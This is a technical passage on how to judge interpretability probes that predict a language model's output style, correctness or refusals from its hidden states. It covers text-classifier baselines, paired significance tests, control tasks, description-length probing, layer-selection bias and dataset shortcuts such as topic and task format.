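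A probe can still beat a text classifier, because the inequality concerns an ideal reader of the prompt, who could run the model and look at the answer. A classifier that counts words extracts far less from the prompt. The hidden state may, for instance, encode that a question is sarcastic. Any capable language model could detect that from the text, so the hidden state would just be a convenient summary of the prompt. But it might also reflect that this particular model lacks information about the film in the question and is about to hedge. That would be information about the model itself, and comparing the probe with a word-count classifier is a poor way to test for it.

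### Baselines from weak to strong

| Baseline | What the classifier gets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| prompt length and category | a few numbers or labels | almost all of the wording |
| word counts (TF-IDF) | a weight for each word | word order and most paraphrases |
| sentence embedding | one vector from a separate text encoder | how the model under study will respond |
| output entropy | how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are | which tokens are likely, and most of what comes later |
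| another model's hidden states | the vector a comparable model computes for the same prompt | anything specific to the model under study |

In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in the prompt by ln(N/n), where N is the number of prompts and n is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 prompts, "haiku" gets a factor of 4.6 if it appears in ten of them, while "the" gets 0.1 if it appears in 900. Unlike the others in the table, output entropy requires running the model under study, though not access to its hidden states.

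Kazei compared probes with four classifiers that used only the prompt: TF-IDF, a set of numerical features of the question, those features plus the question's subject area, and all of these plus a label for expected difficulty. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe beat the best of the four by about 3 percentage points at most. It was 2.4 points better on all 784 questions and 2.5 points worse on obscure ones. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, so these differences are hard to distinguish from zero.

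The probe did better at separating questions the model would refuse from questions where it would invent an answer, beating TF-IDF by 7.4 points, with a variation of about 2 points between folds. The margin over the best baseline was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between folds. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so a recent date in the question was probably enough to predict most of its refusals.

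Of the labels in these comparisons, whether the model refuses or invents an answer is the closest to style, but this also weakens the result, because the probe may only be predicting the first word of the response. When Kazei passed the Qwen probe's direction through the model's output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the word that opens nearly every refusal. The probe was also most accurate at the last layer, just before the model outputs its first token. A classifier given the model's probability of starting with "As" might have done just as well, but none of the four baselines tests this because they all use only the prompt.

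The margin also depends on the model. On two sets of trivia questions, Llama's hidden states beat the best baseline at predicting correctness by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while Qwen's beat it by 4.4 and 9.6. Across 30 random subsamples of the first set, the margin ranged from 20.6 to 29.0 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 6.5 for Qwen. These ranges don't overlap, but they are not confidence intervals and show only how much the result varies between subsamples of the same questions. A larger Qwen model, with more parameters than the Llama model, gained only 5.8 points on the first set, so size doesn't explain the difference.

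*Structured but Silent* adds sentence embeddings to the comparison. Its probes classify a request by whether answering it requires outside information, computation, or an action such as a booking, so the labels describe the request and not the model's response. For a harder test, the researchers had a language model write 220 queries with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but the requested number is already in the query. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.1% of the time on the label that each query was designed to disguise, compared with 61.8% to 62.3% for word counts, short character and word sequences, and sentence embeddings.

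The gap was smaller on ordinary queries, where the probe got all three labels right 94% of the time and the best text classifier did so 86% of the time. On the misleading queries, the figures were 60% and 39%. The researchers worded the misleading queries to mislead anything that relies on surface cues, so the larger gap is good evidence that the probe uses more than those cues but a poor estimate of its advantage on everyday prompts.

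Text classifiers also do fairly well on text the model has already written. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted passages of written reasoning by function, such as recalling a formula or breaking a problem into parts. For Qwen3-8B, the better of two word-count classifiers had an AUROC of 0.849, and a probe on the hidden states had 0.937. The word-count classifier therefore had roughly four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

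### Testing a five-point lead

The probe's lead over even a fair baseline could be luck. In an invented example, a probe and a text classifier each predict whether the answers to 200 test prompts will be formal. The probe gets 172 right, or 86%, and the text classifier gets 162, or 81%.

| Invented example | Text classifier right | Text classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 150 | 22 | 172 |
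| Probe wrong | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| **Total** | **162** | **38** | **200** |

The probe and the text classifier are both right or both wrong on 166 of the 200 prompts, so only the other 34 help show which predicts better. Only the probe is right on 22 of these, and only the text classifier is right on 12. If the two were equally good, each of the 34 would be like a fair coin toss, and the exact McNemar test gives a probability of about 0.12 for a split at least this uneven in either direction. The probe's lead is five points, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.7 to +10.7, which does not establish that the probe is better. With twice as many prompts in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.02.

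The two accuracies alone are not enough to run the test. If only the probe had been right on 11 prompts and only the text classifier on one, the scores would still be 172 and 162, but the p-value would be 0.006. Studies should therefore report how often the two methods disagree, or an interval for the difference in accuracy.

The published accuracies on the misleading queries in *Structured but Silent* are enough to compare the probe with the best text classifier, because the gap is so wide. They correspond to 174 correct answers for the probe and 137 for the classifier. In the least favourable split that these totals allow, the probe alone is right on 83 queries and the classifier alone on 46, which would still give a p-value below 0.01 if the queries are independent.

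Researchers usually bootstrap AUROC because it doesn't give a simple count of the prompts on which each predictor wins. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause* for 135 families of physics problems. Each family contains four versions of one problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. The label records whether the detail reduced the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. They drew 135 families at random, allowing repeats, and recorded the difference between the two predictors' scores on that draw. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. An unusually easy draw tends to raise both scores, so comparing the predictors on the same draw removes much of that noise.

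The probe, at layer 18 of 28, had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for TF-IDF and 0.727 for a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The probe scored well above TF-IDF, but its advantage over the entropy classifier was only 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to +0.141. That interval doesn't account for layer 18 having been chosen as the best of 28. The comparison is too small to rule out a useful advantage over the entropy classifier, but it gives no good evidence of one. Mishra and colleagues recommend paired comparison with a trained baseline of this kind as the default.

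### Another model's hidden states

A researcher can test whether a signal is specific to a model by training a second probe on another model's hidden states, using the same prompts and labels. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this for correctness in *Masked by Consensus*, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, one probe predicted from Llama's hidden states whether Llama would answer a question correctly, and another predicted from Gemma's hidden states whether Llama would. They also tried a separate embedding model as the second model.

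On the full test sets, the other models' hidden states predicted about as well as the model's own on mathematics and, for two of the three models, on factual questions. Most of what these probes find is therefore also present in the hidden states of any comparable model given the same question.

However, the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. The two models in each pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a hidden state that predicts Gemma's success also helps to predict Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own hidden states now had a significant advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for every model and dataset, but still had none in mathematics. The factual advantage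 appeared from the early-to-middle layers onwards and grew with depth.

Restricting the test to disagreements probably exaggerates this advantage. If the probe on Gemma's states relies partly on signs of Gemma's own success, those signs will push its predictions in the wrong direction on the tested questions, where Llama does the opposite. But this can happen only if Gemma's states contain information specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence that they do.

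Studies of whether models can describe their own behaviour have had conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Both studies used the models' written output, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

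### What carries over to style

None of these comparisons tests predictions of a response's style. Their labels are correctness, refusal, the requirements of a request, the function of a passage and sensitivity to irrelevant details. Researchers could use the same baselines and paired tests to study formality or hedging, but they can't assume the margins would be the same.

For style, the test with a second model would predict the formality of Llama's answers from Qwen's hidden states. A constant difference between the models wouldn't give Llama's states an advantage. If Llama's answers were always 50 tokens longer than Qwen's, the probe on Qwen's states would learn to add 50, because it is trained on the lengths of Llama's answers. Llama's states can predict better only if the two models differ in which prompts get longer or more formal answers. Chat models probably agree a good deal on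 that, so a test restricted to prompts where their styles differ would be useful here too.

The model's next-token probabilities may be a stronger baseline for style than for correctness, because the first word of a response often shows its tone. Any claim that hidden states predict tone should therefore be tested against a classifier trained on those probabilities.

### Separating responses to the same prompt

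Sampling many responses to the same prompt controls for the prompt completely. The responses all share the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so that state can predict only the mix of styles, such as 70% formal and 30% casual. Once the model has written a few tokens, the hidden states differ between samples, and researchers can test whether a probe predicts each response's style from them.

An example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well using only differences between prompts. A coding agent, which is a language model that works in many steps, attempted two tasks ten times each, failing the first task once and the second nine times. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each attempt and gives it the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100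 ways to pair a failed attempt with a successful one, the predictor ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, although it cannot distinguish between two attempts at the same task.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within prompts) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between prompts)

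where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same prompt. Any predictor that uses only the prompt scores exactly 0.5 within prompts. With one response per prompt, as in most probing studies, λ is 0, and the pooled score is entirely about differences between prompts.

Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts from early hidden states whether a model will solve a maths problem. After four tokens of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.849 with all problems pooled, but 0.496, about chance, within individual problems. The coding agents showed the same drop. Probes on hidden states from the first ten turns averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks for two models, each of which attempted 500 tasks ten times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a true value of about 0.55 for one of these models, so a weak signal remains possible. Measures taken from the model's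 output probabilities show a similar gap. One such measure in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 80% of the time when they came from different questions, but only 58% when they came from the same question.

These results concern correctness, and style may behave differently. A mistake a thousand tokens later can make a solution wrong, whereas a letter's register is often obvious from its first sentence. Hidden states from early in the output could therefore separate formal samples from casual ones quite well, but so could the opening words. The state after k tokens depends only on the prompt and those k tokens, so the information inequality also applies to this longer text.

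A test of style would therefore need to compare the probe with a text classifier in two ways. At the end of the prompt, both would predict the share of formal responses to each new prompt. After five, ten or twenty tokens of the response, both would separate the formal and casual responses to a single prompt, with the classifier reading the same tokens as the model. A second language model used as the classifier would be a stronger baseline than word counts, since it can also detect a formal opening.

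## How a probe can score well without the model's help

When a probe beats a good text classifier, part of its score may still come from how it was trained. A probe typically has thousands of input features and only a few hundred labelled responses, so it can memorise patterns that have little to do with style. Researchers also tend to train one probe per layer and report the best, which raises the reported score even when no layer predicts style better than chance. Several controls measure these effects, though some are harder to interpret than they look.

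### Fitting arbitrary labels

Suppose a researcher has 300 responses, and the hidden state for each has 4,096 entries. Label formal responses +1 and casual ones −1. A linear probe matches every label exactly if its weights w satisfy

w·hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 300

Fitting a linear probe to 300 hidden states, each with 4,096 dimensions, means solving 300 equations for the probe's 4,096 weights. Unless some of the hidden states are exact linear combinations of others, the equations have a solution for any labels, even ones assigned by tossing a coin.

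*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows the effect in an experiment. Hai and Li trained probes on sentences' hidden states to identify which of two demographic groups each sentence mentioned, but 70% of the sentences mentioned neither and had random labels. The AUROC was still close to 1 on the training sentences, but only 0.67 to 0.73 on new sentences, with 300 sentences in the dataset.

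Scoring the probe on unseen responses solves this problem if the labels of different responses are unrelated, but they rarely are. If a model answers every question about tax formally, a probe can learn to recognise tax and will also classify the responses to new tax questions correctly. The probe has then learned which register usually goes with each topic, but the researcher could mistake this for a direction that represents formality.

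### Random tags for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can learn such a list. They used ELMo, an earlier language model with recurrent rather than transformer layers, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can label "dog" correctly in a new sentence only by identifying the word and applying the tag it learned in training, and it can do no better than chance on words that were not in the training data.

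Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| the same network with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. It could therefore have reached much of its 97.3% on the real tags by memorising words. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, helped by a training set of almost a million words.

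Cutting the probe to ten hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Penalizing large weights also helped at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not help here, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. Topics could cause the same problem in studies that rank layers by how well they predict style. When prompts contained examples, topics formed much clearer clusters in the first half of Llama-3-8B than in the second.

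### A control task for style

Words recur, but each response in a style dataset usually appears only once. Giving every response its own random label would be useless as a control, because any probe would score 50% on new responses. The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs, such as an author, a topic or a prompt template.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, 25 on each of 40 topics. The researcher randomly labels 20 topics "formal" and the other 20 "casual", then trains the probe on 20 prompts from each topic and tests it on the remaining five. If the probe is 86% accurate with the real labels and 83% accurate with the random ones, it can evidently learn a label for each topic, so the 86% is poor evidence that the hidden states represent formality. If it scored only 55% with the random labels, learning a label for each topic could explain very little of its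 accuracy with the real ones. The researcher should repeat the control with several random assignments, since one of them may happen to resemble the real labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the idea to token positions. Its probes look at hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether copying a state into another run, in which the model answers immediately, will produce the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning produce it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study tests for this with two controls. One gives each position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels.

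| Labels | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. Both controls used the same cross-validation as the real probes, with all states from one question in the same fold.

For style, shuffling labels within topics may be more useful than assigning random labels to topics, because it shows how much a probe would gain by memorising topics rather than how well it could memorise them. If exactly half the responses on every topic are formal, memorising topics doesn't help the probe predict style. It could then score 83% with random topic labels but 50% with labels shuffled within topics.

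Researchers can also hold out whole groups of examples. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes to detect, among other things, whether a character in a story acted intentionally. For stories written from templates, they trained the probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on the eighth. Memorising the seven types doesn't help a probe with a new one, so no random-label control is necessary.

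Yu and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels and found that they stayed near chance, which is evidence against errors such as scoring a probe on its own training data. But ordinary shuffling breaks the link between a group and its label, so even a probe that could easily memorise groups would stay near chance.

### Counting the bits

Selectivity compares final accuracies but doesn't measure how much data the probe needed to reach them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this by treating probing as data compression. In this setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

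She sends them in blocks. Bob has no probe for the first block, so with K possible labels each one costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a correct prediction made with 90% confidence costs 0.15 bits and a 50% guess costs 1. After each block they retrain on everything sent. The total is

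L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + …]

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(block) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

In an invented example, each of 800 responses has two labels, one for its actual register and one assigned at random to its topic. The example assumes that the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

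| Labels sent | Probability, register | Cost in bits | Probability, random | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 0.85 | 47 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 0.90 | 61 | 0.85 | 94 |
| **Total** | | **240** | | **383** |

Even if both probes reach 0.90 accuracy after training on all 800 labels, their codelengths differ by 143 bits, because a probe can learn one general rule about register from the first hundred responses but needs examples of every topic to learn the random labels.

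Voita and Titov tested the method on the part-of-speech tags and random tags described above, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 has no information about context, so every "run" has the same vector. A probe can use that vector to recall a fixed random tag but not to tell the noun from the verb, which is probably why accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones (selectivity −2.6). Yet the codelength for the random tags was 1.7 times that for the real ones. Codelength also changed less than accuracy when the researchers varied the size of the probe.

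The method is less sensitive with small datasets. Voita and Titov could begin with 0.1% of their data, about 950 labels. A study with 400 responses might use a quarter of them in the first block, which has the same code length whether the labels are real or random. The order of the responses also matters more when there are fewer of them, so the researcher should average over several orders.

### What control accuracy measures

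A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. With the copy, accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a small neural network probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a logistic regression probe.

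Selectivity is harder to interpret for style. If a model's hidden states clearly represent both topic and formality, a probe will do well on the topic control, and its selectivity will be low. Low selectivity therefore shows only that memorised topics could explain the result.

Li and colleagues found a contradiction of this kind. They trained a short prefix of artificial tokens that led GPT-2 itself to output the tag, instead of training a separate probe. This method was the least selective of those they compared, with 94.3% accuracy on real tags and 74.5% on random ones. But by the test on the untrained copy, it was the method least able to learn the task on its own. It got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the neural probe got 47.9%.

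A deeper objection comes from Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, who argue that there is no reason to prefer a weak probe at all. On their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state h and the label y, and for any probe

I(h; y) ≥ H(y) − expected cost per new label in bits

With balanced formal and casual labels, the label entropy H(y) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has an average loss of 0.6 bits on new labels, the hidden state has at least 0.4 bits of information about register. If a neural network has an average loss of 0.5 bits, the hidden state has at least 0.5 bits. Both lower bounds are correct, and the network's is closer to the real amount.

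The argument is sound if the question is how much information exists. But an ideal probe on the state at the end of the prompt would mostly measure how far the prompt determines the style. Whether the geometry of hidden states predicts style depends on how easily the information can be read, and a simple probe or a codelength measures that better.

A more flexible probe also often performs worse in practice. Hai and Li compared linear probes with two nonlinear kinds in 72 settings, each with 300 sentences. The median AUROC was 0.015 lower for a small neural network and 0.068 lower for a support vector machine with curved boundaries. With a few hundred labels, overfitting can easily cancel the benefit of a probe's flexibility.

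### Untrained models and random projections

An untrained transformer still gives different words different vectors and still mixes them through attention, so a probe can learn a surprising amount from it. Li and colleagues report how much for several tasks:

| Task, neural network probe | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 94.0% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
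| type of named entity | 88.4% | 35.9% | 15.9% |
| whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 87.1% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

On the last task, the trained model adds less than nine points to the proper baseline. Comparing the 87.1% score with 50%, because the task has two possible answers, would overstate the model's contribution.

To apply this to style, a researcher would pass the same prompts through an untrained copy of the chat model and use its hidden states to predict the style of the trained model's responses, since the copy's own responses would be gibberish. If a probe did much better with the trained model's hidden states, that would show that training made the style easier to predict, but not that the trained states represent style as such, because training also makes topics easier to recognise.

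A probe may also benefit simply from having many inputs, which researchers can test with random projection. They multiply each hidden state by a fixed random matrix that reduces it to, say, 64 numbers, then train the probe on those. Yu and colleagues found that probes on the full hidden states generally did better than probes on 64-number projections in all five of their models.

A probe on the full hidden state can easily outscore one on a random projection of it. If hidden states varied equally in all directions, projecting 4,096 entries down to 64 would shrink the separation between two classes to about an eighth, relative to the spread within each class. Two classes four standard deviations apart would then be half a standard deviation apart, and the best possible AUROC would fall from 0.998 to about 0.64. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the loss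 could be larger or smaller. A projection that scores nearly as well as the full state is more informative, because it suggests that the signal is strong or widely spread and that the probe does not need thousands of inputs to find it.

### The best of forty layers

Choosing a layer after seeing the scores is part of fitting the probe. Suppose a probe has no information at any layer and guesses the register of 200 test responses, half of them formal. Its accuracy at one layer has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.54 percentage points. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if the layers are independent, the best of 40 has an expected accuracy of 50 + 2.16 × 3.54, or about 57.6%.

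Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the excess over 50% would shrink to √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, times its value for independent scores.

| Probes tried | Expected best, independent | Expected best, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 52.4% |
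| 40 (one per layer) | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| 320 (8 settings at each of 40 layers) | 60.2% | 54.6% |

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. The researcher trains a probe at every layer on one set of prompts, picks the best layer on a second set, and reports that layer's accuracy on a third. If there is no signal, the choice of layer is arbitrary and the expected accuracy on the third set is 50%.

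A study with too few prompts for three sets can use nested cross-validation instead. The chain-of-thought study used it to choose the penalty on the probe's weights. For each of five folds, the researchers compared penalties by cross-validation within the other four, retrained the probe with the best penalty, and only then scored the held-out fold. A study of style could choose the layer in the same loop. Alternatively, it could shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, and record the best layer's score, perhaps a thousand times. The best score with the real labels should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. This test automatically accounts for the correlation between layers.

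Picking the best-scoring layer can inflate a probe's score, which matters for claims about depth. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT, with 30% of the sentences mentioning a group. The last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised AUROC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. Some of that gain probably comes from picking the highest of many scores. In five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second, which makes sense for a label that depends on single words such as "man" or "woman".

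Cross-validation can also make chance results look significant. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 7% to 11% of the time, because the probes for different folds share training data and their errors are related. When they counted five random re-splits of the same data as five independent experiments, the rate rose to between 22% and 37%. In a set of 24 comparisons, the ordinary test had a 0.83 to 0.95 probability of raising at least one false alarm. They reduced this to 0.03 or less by multiplying the standard error by 1.4 and dividing the significance threshold by 24.

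### When a failed probe means something

A probe may fail either because the hidden states contain no usable information about style or because the test was too small to detect it. Hai and Li work out how to tell these two causes apart when only some texts contain evidence about the label.

Suppose a share α of prompts contain a clear cue to the register of the response, and the rest contain none. Given a random formal case and a random casual one, a perfect probe ranks them correctly if at least one has a cue. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it has to guess. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

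1 − (1 − α)²/2

With α = 0.3, this is 0.755. Hai and Li measured 0.67 to 0.73 when that share of sentences mentioned a group, and 1.000 when every sentence did. They used the same models and probing method both times, so an AUROC of 0.7 may be low because few prompts contain a cue, rather than because the model represents the cue weakly.

The number of test prompts needed follows from the spread of AUROC under chance. For a single held-out test set with balanced classes, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the signal, it is approximately

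n = (1.64 + 0.84)² / (3 × (AUROC − 0.5)²)

| Share of prompts with a cue | AUROC of a perfect probe | Test prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | about 30 |
| 10% | 0.595 | about 230 |
| 5% | 0.549 | about 870 |
| 2% | 0.520 | about 5,300 |

If 5% of prompts contain a cue and the researcher tests on 200 prompts, even a perfect probe will fail to reach statistical significance about two-thirds of the time. Hai and Li argue that such a result should be treated as "underpowered" rather than as evidence of absence.

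Real probes need more data than this because they must first learn the right direction. On artificial data, the share of texts with a cue had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum before learned probes detected the cue half the time. When the share is small, the number of prompts needed grows with its inverse square, so learned probes need roughly four to six times as many prompts. Using pooled cross-validation instead of one held-out set roughly doubles that number again.

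A probe may fail to predict style because of a fault in the procedure that a larger test set would not fix. A researcher can check for such a fault by training the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict something they almost certainly contain, such as the topic of the prompt. If that probe fails too, the failure to predict style is not evidence that the hidden states lack information about style. Even if the procedure is sound, a null result applies only to the kind of probe, the layers and the token position tested.

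Researchers can report a failed probe most clearly by giving a confidence interval. With 100 balanced test responses and an AUROC of 0.51, the approximate 95% interval is 0.40 to 0.62, so the probe may still be a useful predictor. With 2,000 responses and the same AUROC, the interval is 0.485 to 0.535, and the researcher can conclude that the probe has little or no ability to predict style on similar prompts.

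## Shortcuts in the data: topic, format and prompt wording

A probe that has learned only which register goes with each topic falls to chance on shuffled labels, just as a sound probe would, so passing that test doesn't show that a probe has learned style. Researchers call a misleading feature such as topic a shortcut. The format of the prompt and the exact words a researcher uses to elicit a style can mislead a probe just as badly, and they are easier to overlook.

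### A perfect score on three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, but the design problem they describe applies equally to style. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, gave all 750 to Qwen3-14B, and labelled each task with the kind of reasoning its benchmark is meant to test.

| Benchmark | Label | Task | Answer options |
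|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | deductive | logic questions about a passage | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | inductive | science questions | 4 |
| αNLI | abductive | choosing the best explanation of two observations | 2 |

They trained a linear probe at every layer on the hidden state of the last prompt token. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. In a test with 5,000 shuffles of the labels, the probability of such a score by chance was below 0.0002. The three groups also formed separate clusters, with intrinsic dimensions from 20.6 to 33.6. Many papers would present this as evidence that late layers represent types of reasoning.

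But every deductive task came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. A second probe, trained to predict the benchmark, necessarily also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels divide the tasks in the same way.

Sahoo and colleagues then tested which features of the benchmarks the probe relied on. A classifier that received only the number of answer options scored 33.3%. They take this as confirmation that the number is easy to exploit, but 33.3% is what guessing gives. A classifier that used the number properly would get every αNLI task right and half of the others, and score 66.7%, so something probably went wrong in this check. In a more informative test, they used only the two four-option benchmarks. The probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They attribute this to differences in vocabulary, syntax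 and subject, but a real difference between deduction and induction would have produced the same result.

### What the regression removed

The paper's main evidence comes from residualising the hidden states. The researchers predicted each hidden state from three unwanted features (the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response) and kept only the part that the prediction missed. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation.

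That conclusion doesn't follow, because one of the removed features was the label under another name. Given only the source benchmark, the best linear prediction of a hidden state is the average for that benchmark, and subtracting it gives all three groups the same average. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that one coordinate of the hidden state records the type of reasoning and is unaffected by format:

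| Benchmark | Coordinate in three tasks | Average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| ARC | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 |
| αNLI | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |

The coordinate separated the groups perfectly before the subtraction but is useless afterwards. Logistic regression can't make up for this, because when balanced classes have identical means, it fits the training data best with all its weights at zero. The researchers' version of regression shrinks the subtraction slightly, but accuracy should still drop to about chance whatever the hidden states contained.

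Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that including the source may have removed real signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, and leave that analysis to future work. So the study shows that this design can't distinguish format from reasoning, but not that the model has no geometry for reasoning. They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The written reasoning matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, which suggests that the model reasons in much the same way for all three types. However, the comparison is crude and concerns the text rather than the hidden states. A separate steering test addresses whether the model uses the directions.

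Response length is an odd feature to remove from a hidden state at the end of the prompt, since the model hasn't written the response yet. In a study of output style, length may be what the researcher wants to predict.

### Crossing style with topic

A crossed dataset, in which every label occurs with every value of the suspected shortcut, solves this problem. For reasoning, that would mean writing deductive, inductive and abductive problems on the same subjects, each in a two-option and a four-option format. A probe trained on one format and tested on the other could not succeed by detecting the format.

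For formality, suppose that all the formal answers are about tax and all the casual ones about travel. A difference of means then mixes topic with register, even if each simply adds its own part to the hidden state. If both registers occur with both topics, the researcher can compare formal with casual answers within each topic and average the results:

½ [(formal tax − casual tax) + (formal travel − casual travel)] = register difference

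The two differences in the brackets are also worth comparing, because their average doesn't show whether they point in similar directions. If they point in very different directions, the model has no single direction for formality.

Real datasets usually fall between these extremes, and residualising can help with them. If two topics are equally large, and a share p of the answers on one and 1 − p on the other are formal, subtracting each topic's average hidden state leaves a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the register difference.

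| Formal answers, tax and travel | Register difference left after removing topic |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100% |
| 80% and 20% | 64% |
| 95% and 5% | 19% |
| 100% and 0% | 0% |

The reasoning study corresponds to the last row.

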